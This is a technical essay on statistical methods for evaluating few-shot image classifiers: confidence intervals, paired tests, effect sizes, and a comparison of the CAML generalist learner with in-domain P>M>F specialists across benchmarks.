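Fifty and colleagues' tables probably mislabel 95% intervals as standard errors. For the nearest-centroid rule on frozen CLIP features, they report 82.0 ± 0.2 on 5-way 5-shot Aircraft tasks. If 0.2 is a standard error over 10,000 tasks, then s, the standard deviation of accuracy across tasks, is about 20 points. But the intervals of Lafargue and colleagues, who used CLIP on the same kind of task, imply an s of about 11 points on Aircraft. That would give a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% interval of ±0.2, so the reported 0.2 looks like the half-width of a 95% interval. The CUB figures suggest the same. Fifty and colleagues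 have released their code, trained models and test sets, so rerunning the evaluation would settle the question.

A ± figure may be a standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval, and which one it is can change whether a difference is distinguishable from chance. On 5-way 1-shot CUB tasks, the generalist scored 91.8 ± 0.2 and the specialist 92.3. Fifty and colleagues report no ± figure for any specialist, so we assume 0.2 for this one too. If both figures are standard errors, the 95% interval for the half-point gap is ±0.55, and the gap could be chance. If they are half-widths, the interval is ±0.28, and the specialist is ahead on these images. Papers should state which quantity they report, the number of tasks, and the standard deviation across tasks, so that readers can calculate the standard error and the interval themselves.

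### Tasks that share images

The interval formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but most evaluators sample with replacement, so later tasks reuse images from earlier ones. The textures dataset in Meta-Dataset has only 840 test images. A 5-way 5-shot task with 15 query images per class uses 100 of them, so 600 tasks use each image about 71 times on average. Drawing more tasks can make the interval arbitrarily narrow without adding any new images.

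Lafargue and colleagues call the result a closed interval. It covers the scores that new tasks drawn from the same images would give. Readers usually want an open interval, which covers the scores that new images of the same kind would give. To estimate one, Lafargue and colleagues sample without replacement. Their program picks five classes that still have at least 20 images each, draws a task from them, deletes its images from the pool, and repeats until fewer than five classes have enough left. The texture images allow at most eight tasks. With so few tasks, the multiplier 1.96 is too small, and Student's t-distribution gives a larger one (2.36 for eight tasks).

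They tried both procedures on nine of Meta-Dataset's ten datasets, leaving out ImageNet. The table gives some of their results for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fitted to CLIP features.

| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy with replacement (600 tasks) | Accuracy without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
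| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Quick Draw | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

Open intervals were wider than closed ones on seven of the nine datasets, and almost nine times as wide on textures. (The paper's text mistakenly reverses this comparison, stating that closed intervals were on average 3.8 times larger.) Open intervals were narrower on Quick Draw and MSCOCO because the pool was large enough for more than 600 tasks without reuse, so sampling with replacement does no harm on datasets of that size.

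Even an open interval leaves out some of the uncertainty about new classes. The 840 texture images come from seven classes of 120 images each, so every task uses five of the same seven textures. The interval accounts for new photographs of those textures but gives little information about performance on an eighth texture. To make claims about textures in general, an evaluator needs more test classes, and extra images of the existing ones won't help much.

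The two procedures also produced different averages. On traffic signs, sampling without replacement lowered accuracy by six points, far more than either interval would explain. This is probably because some signs have many more images than others. As the small classes run out, the remaining tasks come from the large ones, which then count for more in the average. Lafargue and colleagues don't discuss this shift. An evaluator could prevent most of it by cutting every class to the same number of images before sampling.

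### Comparing learners on identical tasks

Open intervals are often too wide to distinguish two learners, but much of their width comes from differences in task difficulty. In a paired test, the evaluator runs both learners on the same tasks, subtracts one accuracy from the other on each task, and computes an interval for the average difference. Here is an invented example with four tasks.

| Task | Learner A | Learner B | Difference |
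|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 72% | 3 |
| 3 | 82% | 80% | 2 |
| 4 | 91% | 88% | 3 |
| Mean | 77% | 74.5% | 2.5 |

Each learner's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 13 points across tasks. If we treat the two sets of accuracies as separate samples, their means differ by 2.5 points with a standard error of 9.2, which is no evidence that the learners differ. But the difference between the learners hardly varies from task to task, so its mean has a standard error of only 0.3 points.

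Real differences are less regular. The gain depends on the covariance between the two accuracies A and B, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

If both learners have the same standard deviation s and their accuracies have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)). Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675 between two methods on traffic signs. At that correlation, with s at 10 points and 600 tasks, testing both learners on the same tasks would narrow the interval for the difference from ±1.13 to ±0.65 points, about as much as tripling the number of tasks would.

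To see how much the choice of method matters, Lafargue and colleagues combined two backbones (CLIP and DINO) with three classifiers (nearest centroid, logistic regression and fine-tuning). The six combinations form 15 pairs, which gave 135 comparisons across nine datasets.

| Procedure | Conclusive comparisons out of 135 |
|---|---|
| With replacement, separate intervals | 114 |
| Without replacement, separate intervals | 57 |
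| Without replacement, paired | 94 |

Half of the conclusive results became inconclusive when tasks were sampled without replacement, so that the intervals allowed for new images. Paired tests restored most of the lost results. In 27 cases, a difference was significant with replacement, inconclusive without it, and significant again in the paired test. Lafargue and colleagues also count 12 cases in which the paired test failed to confirm the original finding. That count must be too low if all these figures cover the same comparisons, because 114 differences were significant with replacement and only 94 were significant in the paired test, which leaves at least 20 unconfirmed.

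The rise from 57 to 94 also slightly overstates the benefit of pairing, because part of it comes from dropping an overly strict rule. For separate intervals, Lafargue and colleagues called a comparison conclusive only if the two intervals did not overlap. With two independent intervals of ±1 point, this rule requires a gap of 2 points, while a standard test of the difference requires only 1.4.

On traffic signs, fine-tuned DINO was significantly better than nearest-centroid CLIP when sampling was with replacement, but significantly worse in the paired test without replacement. The new sampling procedure must have caused this reversal, because the mean of the differences always equals the difference of the means, so pairing cannot change which method has the higher average. The shift in averages on traffic signs suggests that the procedure probably gave more weight to the common signs, on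 which CLIP may do relatively well. Lafargue and colleagues instead take the reversal to mean that a method can win on one particular dataset and lose on the wider population of images it represents. Given the simpler explanation, the reversal is weak evidence about closed and open intervals, but it does show that the weighting of classes can change which method wins.

Sampling without replacement also forces a choice about the number of query images. With fewer per task, each score is noisier but the pool yields more tasks. Suppose that a task has K classes with S support and Q query images each, and that the pool holds M images. It then yields about M/(K(Q + S)) tasks. Write the variance of a single task's accuracy as a + b/Q, where a comes from the choice of classes and support images and b/Q from the luck of the queries. The variance of the average is

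$$\frac{K(Q+S)}{M}\left(a+\frac{b}{Q}\right)$$

which is smallest when Q = √(Sb/a). For example, suppose that a learner classifies 80% of queries correctly and that its true accuracy varies between 5-way 5-shot tasks with a standard deviation of 8 points. Then a is 0.0064, b is 0.8 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.032, and the best Q is 5. Lafargue and colleagues found about the same value on real images: 1 query per class at one shot, 5 at five shots and 7 at ten. In the example, using 5 queries instead of the customary 15 narrows the interval by about 13%. This is a modest gain, and in their experiments it raised the number of conclusive comparisons only from 94 to 97.

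Paired tests need little extra work. Luo and colleagues fix the random seed so that every method gets the same tasks in the same order. The evaluator should also publish each learner's accuracy on each task, so that someone with a new learner can run a paired comparison later. Fifty and colleagues reported only separate averages for the generalist and the specialists, so readers cannot calculate a paired interval from their tables.

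### How large a difference is

With enough tasks, even a difference of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant, so Luo and colleagues also report an effect size. They compared fine-tuning a whole network with LoRA, which trains fewer parameters by leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. Their effect size is Cohen's d, the mean of the paired differences divided by their standard deviation. LoRA scored 0.85 points higher over all ten datasets. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equal, was 0.0000009. But d was 0.22, which is conventionally considered small, and they conclude that the practical difference is minimal.

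They state that the comparison used 600 tasks per dataset, or 6,000 in total. A reader can check this, because the p-value of a paired test depends only on the number of tasks n and on the statistic t, and

$$t = d\sqrt{n}$$

For Aircraft, the published p-value is 0.49. With d = 0.10, 600 tasks would give t = 2.45 and p = 0.015, while 50 tasks would give t = 0.71 and p = 0.48. The two right-hand columns below repeat this calculation for other datasets, and their values do not appear in the paper.

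| Dataset | LoRA's lead (points) | Size of d | Published p-value | p-value if n = 50 | p-value if n = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.015 |
| Quick Draw | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | below 0.00001 |
| Plant Disease | −0.83 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | below 0.00001 |
| EuroSAT | 1.81 | 0.38 | 0.009 | 0.010 | below 0.00001 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.24 | 0.55 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | below 0.00001 |

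The results for the other five datasets are also consistent with 50 tasks each, allowing for rounding, and the overall result is consistent with about 500 tasks rather than 6,000. The score for full fine-tuning on Aircraft, 63.39%, also appears in another of the paper's tables, which gives averages over 50 tasks. The simplest explanation is that the comparison used 50 tasks per dataset. If it used 600, either the p-values or the effect sizes are wrong.

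The correction matters most for the six of ten datasets on which Luo and colleagues found no significant difference. With 50 tasks, the interval for LoRA's lead on Aircraft runs from about −0.8 to 1.6 points, so either method could be better. If the same effect sizes held over 600 tasks, nine of the ten differences would be significant. Those six results therefore reflect a small sample and do not show that the methods are equal. The broader conclusion still holds, since the interval for the overall lead is only about 0.5 to 1.2 points. However, the lead on CIFAR-100 could be as large as 3.4 points, which would matter to some users.

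Cohen's d is also an awkward measure for this purpose because it depends on how the evaluator builds the tasks. Using fewer query images makes the differences noisier and lowers d, even though the learners are the same. A difference in percentage points, with its paired interval, is easier to interpret, and an evaluator can compare it with the shortfall users would accept.

### Accuracy on a single task

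All these methods estimate a learner's average performance over many tasks, but a user often has only one task. Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that an average suits a service with many users, such as a recommender system, which can tolerate a few bad experiences. In medicine, a task may be detecting one disease, and a learner that fails on it will repeatedly misdiagnose patients.

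They tested whether a user could estimate accuracy on a single task from its support set alone. For 5-way 5-shot tasks, this means training and checking on the same 25 labelled images. Five-fold cross-validation was generally the best of the four methods they tried. It splits the images into five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group. They compared the estimates with accuracy on a large query set. For the nearest-centroid learner on miniImageNet, the cross-validation estimates were wrong by 9.0 points on average, compared with 16.6 points for holding out one part of the support set for testing and 26.5 for a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the support set.

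Leave-one-out cross-validation was wrong by 16.1 points here, although it is often preferred when data are scarce. It tests on one image at a time and trains on the other 24. Removing an image leaves its class with four examples while every other class has five, so the test image always belongs to the class with the fewest. Shimabucoro and colleagues suspect that this imbalance causes the errors, and leave-one-out did get worse as they increased the number of classes in a support set of fixed size. No form of cross-validation works in a 1-shot task, because removing an image removes its whole class.

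Shimabucoro and colleagues put the chance of an error above 10 points at 50% or more for every combination of learner and method. This seems too pessimistic for the best combinations, whose average error was about 9 points. But no method could do much better with so few labels. The nearest-centroid learner's true accuracy averaged 66%. Even 25 fresh labelled images, used only for testing, would give an estimate with a standard error of 9.5 points and an average error of about 7.6. Estimating that accuracy to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 345 labelled test images. Current learners are more accurate, which makes the error somewhat smaller. At a true accuracy of 95%, the average error with 25 test images would be about 3.5 points.

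Users can rarely measure a learner's accuracy on their own task, so the evaluator should publish the spread of accuracies across tasks as well as the mean. If the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 10 points, accuracy will be below 64% on roughly one task in twenty. A hospital may reasonably prefer a learner with a slightly lower mean and fewer tasks with such low accuracy.

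## Training the in-domain comparison model

A few-shot learner can match a badly trained in-domain model without being accurate. It can also match a well-trained one on a benchmark where in-domain training hardly helps. An evaluator therefore has to train the in-domain models properly and measure how much accuracy the training added.

### What a specialist learns from other classes

A specialist is not trained on its test classes, but it can still learn from its training classes which visual differences matter in the field. Suppose a pre-trained backbone represents a photograph of an airliner with two numbers, the first for its paint and the second for its shape. In a 2-way 1-shot task, the support image of type A has features (0, 0) and that of type B has (4, 1). The query is a type B aircraft painted like the type A one, with features (0, 1). Its squared distance is 1 from A and 16 from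 B, so the learner wrongly labels it type A.

Airlines paint every type of aircraft in many colours, so training on other types would shrink the first number, perhaps to a tenth of its size. The type B support image would then be at (0.4, 1), and the squared distances would be 1 and 0.16. The learner would correctly classify an aircraft type that was not in its training data.

The classes in one benchmark usually share a resolution and an image style, such as pen strokes on white paper. The details that distinguish them also tend to be similar in size. A backbone that has adjusted to 32-pixel pictures of cups and lorries has also adjusted to 32-pixel pictures of bridges, and one that distinguishes dozens of aircraft types by their engines and windows can use the same details to recognize another type.

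### How P>M>F trains a specialist

Fifty and colleagues used P>M>F (pre-training, meta-training and fine-tuning) for their in-domain comparison models. Hu and colleagues built it from existing components. In 2022 it beat many few-shot methods that were more complex, though it also had a more modern backbone and more pre-training data than most of them.

The backbone is a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into square patches and relates them to one another. Hu and colleagues mostly use a ViT-small with about 22 million weights, pre-trained with DINO on ImageNet without labels. Fifty and colleagues use ViT-base, which is about four times as large. The pre-training is essential. When Hu and colleagues meta-trained ViT-small from random weights on miniImageNet's training classes, it reached only 49.1% accuracy at five shots, while the pre-trained backbone reached 97.0% with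 no meta-training.

Meta-training applies the nearest-centroid rule, with cosine distance, to tasks from the benchmark's training classes. The loss on each task is the average, over the query set Q, of the negative logarithm of the probability P that the rule gives to the correct class y:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\in Q}\log P_y(x)$$

A query contributes 0.05 to this average if its correct class gets probability 0.95, and 3.0 if that probability is 0.05. Training adjusts all the backbone's weights to reduce this loss.

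Training lasts up to 100 epochs of 2,000 tasks each. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rises from 0.000001 to 0.00005 over the first five epochs and then returns to 0.000001 along a cosine curve. Hu and colleagues used this schedule for every dataset and backbone but acknowledge that it may be suboptimal for some.

Anyone rerunning the pipeline should check its settings against the paper, because the two can differ. The notes to the released code, *P>M>F pipeline for few-shot learning (CVPR2022)* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022), give a training command for Meta-Dataset with a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times the peak rate in the paper. The name of the corresponding released model indicates 0.00005, which matches the paper. The command for CIFAR-FS also fixes the number of shots, so following it means training separate specialists for one and five shots. Eleven benchmarks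 would then need 22 training runs, or 66 with three random seeds.

Fine-tuning is optional. It runs for 50 steps on each test task and uses altered copies of the support images as queries with known labels. A short search sets the learning rate for each dataset.

Fifty and colleagues seem to have skipped fine-tuning. Their specialist's four scores on CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet exactly match the ones Hu and colleagues report for ViT-base without fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues averaged over 600 tasks and Fifty and colleagues over 10,000, so a rerun would be unlikely to reproduce all four exactly. Fifty and colleagues probably took these scores from the earlier paper and trained specialists only for the other nine benchmarks.

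### How much in-domain training adds

To measure the gain, an evaluator can test one backbone before and after meta-training. Hu and colleagues did this with ViT-small and DINO.

| 5-way benchmark | Frozen backbone | Specialist | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 59.1% | 81.1% | 22.0 | 54% |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 79.8% | 92.5% | 12.7 | 63% |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 88.8% | 93.1% | 4.3 | 38% |
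| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 97.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 33% |

Both benchmarks show everyday things, but CIFAR-FS images are tiny and unlike those in the pre-training data, so the in-domain model has much more to learn from them.

For Meta-Dataset, Hu and colleagues meta-trained one model on ImageNet alone and another on the training classes of eight datasets together. Comparing the two separates the effect of training on few-shot tasks from the effect of training on images similar to the test images.

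| Test dataset | Frozen backbone | Meta-trained on ImageNet | Meta-trained on eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 54.3% | 56.9% | 91.8% |
| Aircraft | 62.2% | 60.5% | 88.3% |
| Quick Draw | 60.6% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Fungi | 56.3% | 54.8% | 74.2% |
| CUB (birds) | 85.4% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | 73.5% | 74.7% | 73.5% |
| Flowers | 94.5% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Textures | 83.7% | 84.2% | 81.6% |
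| Traffic signs (in neither training set) | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% |
| MSCOCO (in neither training set) | 54.6% | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| Average | 67.9% | 68.4% | 78.5% |

(The paper's main table gives 67.4% for the frozen backbone. That figure is the average for ViT-base in the supplement, so it is probably a copying error.)

Training on ImageNet tasks added only half a point on average, so nearly all of the larger gain came from in-domain images. The gain was largest on handwritten characters and doodles, whose style is very different from ImageNet's, and on aircraft and fungi, whose classes differ in small details. There was no gain on flowers or ImageNet itself, because the pre-trained features already suited them.

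Because one model was trained on all eight datasets, it is not strictly a specialist, and a separate model for each dataset might do better. The shared model lost two points on textures, perhaps because the other seven datasets caused conflicting updates to its weights. Chen, Tack and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Meta-tuning for Few-shot Generalization Through Sparse Interpolated Experts*, suspect that such interference is one reason why P>M>F does poorly on tasks unlike its training tasks.

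The size of these gains determines how much we can conclude when a generalist matches the specialist. On 5-shot miniImageNet, the frozen backbone is one point behind the specialist, so a generalist could come within a point of the specialist even if it learned nothing from its few-shot training. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, it would have to make up almost 13 points. One point on miniImageNet is a third of the remaining errors, which may matter to a service with millions of users, but detecting a difference this small requires a margin well below one point and enough test images to support it.

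The results of Fifty and colleagues show the same problem. At five shots, their specialists led the frozen-feature baseline by 11.2 points on CIFAR-FS, 7.3 on Aircraft and 6.3 on ChestX, and by at most 3.8 on each of the other eight benchmarks. The generalist lost to the specialists only on the first three, so it matched them only where in-domain training seemed to add little. This comparison is rough because the baseline used CLIP and the specialists used DINO. The generalist's one-shot matches are better evidence, since the specialists led the baseline by 5 to 10 points on several of those benchmarks. On Pascal VOC, however, the specialist and the baseline tied at 72.2% even at one shot.

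### Newer specialists

P>M>F dates from 2022, so a stronger specialist might now exist. The obvious candidates are methods whose papers claim the best results on the standard benchmarks, but such claims often apply only to a particular class of backbone.

In *VT-FSL*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to describe each class from its name and support images, and an image generator to produce extra examples. They claim the best results on ten benchmarks. On miniImageNet their system scored 83.7% at one shot and 88.4% at five, below even the frozen ViT-small in the table above. Its backbone is less than half the size of ViT-small, and most of the methods they compare it with also use small backbones. It would be a weak baseline for a generalist with a modern backbone.

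Liao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) come closer in *EfficientFSL*. They keep the pre-trained transformer fixed and train a small network (1.25 million weights for ViT-small) to extract useful information from each of the transformer's layers. They compare the result with seven recent specialists but not with P>M>F. The supplement by Hu and colleagues makes that comparison possible because it includes backbones of the same sizes with supervised pre-training on the same data.

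| Backbone and labelled pre-training data | Specialist | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small, ImageNet-1K | P>M>F | 97.7% | 99.4% | 86.2% | 93.6% |
| ViT-small, ImageNet-1K | EfficientFSL | 97.4% | 99.1% | 88.8% | 94.6% |
| ViT-base, ImageNet-1K | P>M>F | 99.2% | 99.8% | 88.2% | 94.3% |
| ViT-base, ImageNet-1K | EfficientFSL | 97.6% | 99.0% | 85.3% | 92.6% |
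| ViT-base, ImageNet-21K | P>M>F | 97.2% | 99.2% | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| ViT-base, ImageNet-21K | EfficientFSL | 98.3% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 97.3% |

P>M>F is ahead in seven of the twelve comparisons, even without fine-tuning. Both methods score high on miniImageNet because the pre-training labels cover its test classes. EfficientFSL also moves its centroids towards the unlabelled query images, which many evaluations forbid. Without this step, its one-shot score on CIFAR-FS with the largest pre-training set fell to 90.2%, two points below P>M>F.

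The older pipeline is therefore still a reasonable choice. An evaluator could train both, without the query adjustment, and use whichever does better on each benchmark's validation classes. Chen, Tack and colleagues offer another candidate, which blends pre-trained and meta-trained weights in proportions that depend on the support set. They report better results than P>M>F on Meta-Dataset with additional datasets.

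### Conditions for a fair comparison

The generalist and the specialist should start from the same backbone with the same pre-training. Hu and colleagues recommend a similar rule for all few-shot research, under which researchers may choose any backbone and pre-training data but must report them and show that their method improves on simple baselines built on the same ones. A shared backbone may still suit one method better than the other. In *Exploring Efficient Few-shot Adaptation for Vision Transformers* (2023), DINO pre-training raised the accuracy of one adaptation method on ViT-small by about five points and severely weakened another on a ResNet-34. Repeating the comparison on a second backbone would show whether the first one favoured either method.

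Both models should also receive images of the same size. ViT-small with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches and a 128-pixel image into 64. The released P>M>F models for Meta-Dataset have "128x128" in their names, while Fifty and colleagues trained their generalist at 224 pixels. Comparing the two at these sizes would give the generalist about three times as many patches.

The generalist and the in-domain model should face identical test tasks, so that their scores can be compared with a paired test. Fifty and colleagues may have taken two specialists' scores from an earlier paper, in which case their generalist faced different tasks on those benchmarks. When Xu and colleagues compared their method with earlier work, they reused the classes and set sizes of the earlier tasks but drew new images, which removes only some of the variation due to chance. *PictSure* (2025)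 comes closer to what is needed, evaluating P>M>F and the generalist of Fifty and colleagues together on 2,000 tasks from each of four datasets.

The evaluator should report how much tuning each model received, because any method can look good against a poorly tuned competitor. In Liao and colleagues' tests, a baseline that trains all of ViT-small's weights scored 95.6% on 5-shot miniImageNet. Hu and colleagues got 98.8% from a frozen ViT-small with similar pre-training, so training probably damaged the features. On 1-shot FC100, a benchmark made from CIFAR-100, the same baseline scored 52.9%, while EfficientFSL scored 69.9% and LoRA, which Liao and colleagues say they tuned carefully, scored 69.0%. A specialist that scores below its own frozen backbone has almost certainly been trained badly, and the evaluator should fix it before comparing anything with it.

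Each model also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Sampling more test tasks measures one trained model's score more precisely, but doesn't show how much the score would change in another run. Hu and colleagues later released a new set of P>M>F models, with scores after fine-tuning. For the model trained on eight datasets, the average over Meta-Dataset was 83.1% in both the paper and the release. On MSCOCO, though, the released model scored 59.7% and the one in the paper 62.6%, a larger gap than the random choice of test tasks would explain. The settings may have differed as well as the seeds.

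Fifty and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained a second version of their generalist with a different label encoding. The second version scored three points higher on 1-shot Aircraft tasks and about the same everywhere else, and they attribute the difference to chance in training. A difference that large could determine whether a generalist matches the in-domain model on a given benchmark. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for the difference between two single runs is ±2.8 points. Averaging five runs of each model narrows it to about ±1.2 points.

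### Four models on one backbone

The evaluator should test four models on the same backbone: the frozen-feature baseline, the generalist, the specialist, and the specialist with fine-tuning. Comparing only the generalist and the specialist cannot show whether either gained anything from its training.

Hu and colleagues' results nearly provide the comparison this design needs. Their model meta-trained on ImageNet can stand in for a generalist, though a weak one, and their model trained on eight datasets can stand in for the specialists. The averages below cover the seven datasets that only the second model was trained on.

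| Model | Few-shot training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-feature baseline | None | 71.0% |
| Generalist | ImageNet tasks | 71.1% |
| Specialist | Tasks from the tested datasets | 85.8% |
| Specialist with fine-tuning | The same | 86.5% |

The specialist's lead over the baseline, 14.8 points, is the value of in-domain training. The generalist's lead over the baseline is what it gained from its own few-shot training, here 0.1 points. Writing F, G and S for the accuracies of the frozen baseline, the generalist and the specialist, the share of the in-domain gain that the generalist achieves is

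$$\frac{G-F}{S-F}$$

which is below 1% in this example. A generalist that scored 83% would have achieved 81%, and one that beat the specialist would exceed 100%.

The share is unreliable where in-domain training adds little. On 5-shot miniImageNet, S − F is one point. If G − F is uncertain by 0.3 points, a generalist measured halfway between the baseline and the specialist could have a true share anywhere from 20% to 80%. On such benchmarks, it is better to report the three accuracies and omit the share.

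Fifty and colleagues tested three of the four models, using CLIP as the backbone for the frozen baseline and the generalist but DINO for the specialists. S − F therefore mixes the effect of in-domain training with the difference between the backbones. Adding a frozen DINO baseline would have separated the two without any extra training.

### Whether the specialist may fine-tune

Fine-tuning helps a model much less on datasets it was trained on than on unfamiliar ones. For ViT-small meta-trained on eight datasets, Hu and colleagues report identical scores with and without fine-tuning on six of the eight. They included zero, which leaves the weights unchanged, in their search for a learning rate, and presumably selected it for those six. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points on textures and 1.1 points on ImageNet, the other two datasets. It rose by 34.5 points on traffic signs, which were not in the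 training data.

The stand-in generalist also gained more from fine-tuning than the specialist did. On the seven datasets above, fine-tuning raised the generalist's average from 71.1% to 78.5%, closing about half the gap to the specialist. Someone with time to fine-tune may therefore get much of the benefit of a specialist without the large labelled collection.

But fine-tuning is slow. Encoding the support set of a 5-way 5-shot task takes 25 passes through the backbone, one per image. In the procedure of Hu and colleagues, each of the 50 steps encodes 50 images (the support images and their altered copies) and then computes the changes to the weights, which typically takes about twice as long as the encoding. The whole procedure takes as much computation as roughly 7,500 passes, or 300 times as much as encoding the support set once. Hu and colleagues note that small devices may be unable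 to run it.

If the claim is that a generalist gives immediate answers as accurate as a specialist's, neither model should fine-tune. The generalist then has no advantage in speed. Both models encode each image once. The specialist then only compares distances, while the generalist of Fifty and colleagues runs another network with 302 million weights. Woerner and colleagues reduced this computation in their own learner by processing all the query images together, but their learner still runs a network that the specialist doesn't need. The generalist's advantage is that nobody has to collect labelled data and train a model for each field.

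To test the claim that nobody needs to train specialists any more, the evaluator should compare the generalist with the best specialist a user could have. For a biologist who can wait a minute or two for a result, the options include a fine-tuned specialist. The biologist could also fine-tune the generalist, so the evaluator should add the fine-tuned generalist as a fifth model and report it outside the universal setting.

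In either case, the evaluator must choose the fine-tuning procedure before testing. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained model on 1-shot EuroSAT tasks with nine combinations of learning rate and training length, and average accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 71.0%. An evaluator who chose a combination after seeing the test scores could change a specialist's reported accuracy by almost 30 points. The results should also include the time each model takes per task on the same hardware, so that users can judge whether any gain from fine-tuning is worth the extra time.

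## Deciding whether a general learner matches in-domain training

After testing a generalist and the specialists, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether their accuracies match. Fifty et al. reported accuracies for both on 11 benchmarks and counted 8 successes. The same scores can be summarised in other ways, some much less favourable. The right summary depends on what a user wants to decide.

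### How CAML classifies an image

Fifty and colleagues call their learner CAML, after the title of their paper. It turns each few-shot task into a short sequence in which one label is missing, and predicts that label in four steps:

1. A frozen CLIP backbone turns each support image and one query image into 768 numbers.
2. CAML assigns every class in the task a fixed label vector of 256 numbers and attaches it to the features of that class's support images. The query gets a special "unknown" vector instead. Each image is now a vector of 1,024 numbers.
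3. A transformer with 302 million weights processes all these vectors together, six for a 5-way 1-shot task and 26 for a 5-way 5-shot task. In each layer, it updates every vector using information from all the others.
4. A small network takes the final vector at the query's position and outputs a class.

The order in which a task lists its classes is arbitrary, so the label vectors must not make some pairs of classes look more alike than others. Labelling storks 1, herons 2 and cranes 3, for example, would put storks closer to herons than to cranes. CAML uses vectors of equal length that point as far away from one another as possible. For d classes, the angle θ between any two of them satisfies

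$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{d-1}$$

With three classes, the label vectors lie in a plane, 120° apart. With five, the angle between them is 104.5°, or 1.82 radians. Fifty and colleagues prove, under some symmetry assumptions, that this arrangement makes the classes as easy as possible for the transformer to tell apart. When they let a second version of CAML learn its own label vectors, the average angle was 1.77 radians, so training led to nearly the same arrangement.

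The order of the support images doesn't affect the prediction, but the label vector assigned to each class might. Fifty and colleagues tried all 120 assignments on each of 1,000 miniImageNet tasks, and the probability of the correct class hardly changed, with an average standard deviation of 0.004.

A nearest-centroid classifier computes its centroids without using the query, whereas in CAML the query can change how the transformer represents the support images. Fifty and colleagues illustrate this with a support set that could be sorted either by the object shown or by the artistic medium. A query showing a tower should be matched by object, and one showing a piece of embroidery should be matched by medium. In CLIP's features the embroidery is closest to an oil painting, so a nearest-centroid classifier misclassifies it, while CAML classifies it correctly. This is a single hand-picked example,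 so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it helps.

CAML learned to do this from 5-way tasks drawn from ImageNet, Fungi, MSCOCO and WikiArt, a collection of paintings. Training updated the transformer but not CLIP or the label vectors.

### The scores and the count

The table compares CAML with P>M>F, the pipeline used to train a specialist model for each benchmark. Each difference is CAML's accuracy minus the specialist's, in percentage points.

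| Benchmark | CAML, 1-shot | P>M>F, 1-shot | Difference | CAML, 5-shot | P>M>F, 5-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 82.6% | 72.2% | +10.4 | 89.7% | 84.4% | +5.3 |
| tiered meta-iNat | 81.9% | 74.8% | +7.1 | 91.6% | 89.9% | +1.7 |
| Pascal + Paintings | 63.8% | 60.7% | +3.1 | 78.3% | 74.4% | +3.9 |
| tiered-ImageNet | 95.4% | 93.5% | +1.9 | 98.1% | 97.3% | +0.8 |
| miniImageNet | 96.2% | 95.3% | +0.9 | 98.6% | 98.4% | +0.2 |
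| meta-iNat | 91.2% | 91.2% | 0.0 | 96.3% | 96.1% | +0.2 |
| CUB | 91.8% | 92.3% | −0.5 | 97.1% | 97.0% | +0.1 |
| Paintings | 51.1% | 53.2% | −2.1 | 65.2% | 65.8% | −0.6 |
| ChestX | 21.5% | 27.0% | −5.5 | 22.2% | 32.1% | −9.9 |
| CIFAR-FS | 70.8% | 84.3% | −13.5 | 85.5% | 92.2% | −6.7 |
| Aircraft | 63.3% | 79.8% | −16.5 | 79.1% | 89.3% | −10.2 |
| Mean | | | −1.3 | | | −1.4 |
| Median | | | 0.0 | | | +0.2 |

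CAML scores higher than P>M>F in 12 of the 22 comparisons, ties in one and scores lower in nine. At one shot, it wins five and loses five. Fifty and colleagues name CIFAR-FS, Aircraft and ChestX as the three datasets on which P>M>F did better, but it also did better on Paintings at both shot counts and on CUB at one shot. Paintings and CUB can be among the eight successes only if a small shortfall counts as a match.

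The size of that allowance is the margin. Fifty and colleagues don't state one, but the scores show which margins would produce their count.

| Margin (points) | Matches at 1 shot | Matches at 5 shots | Matches at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

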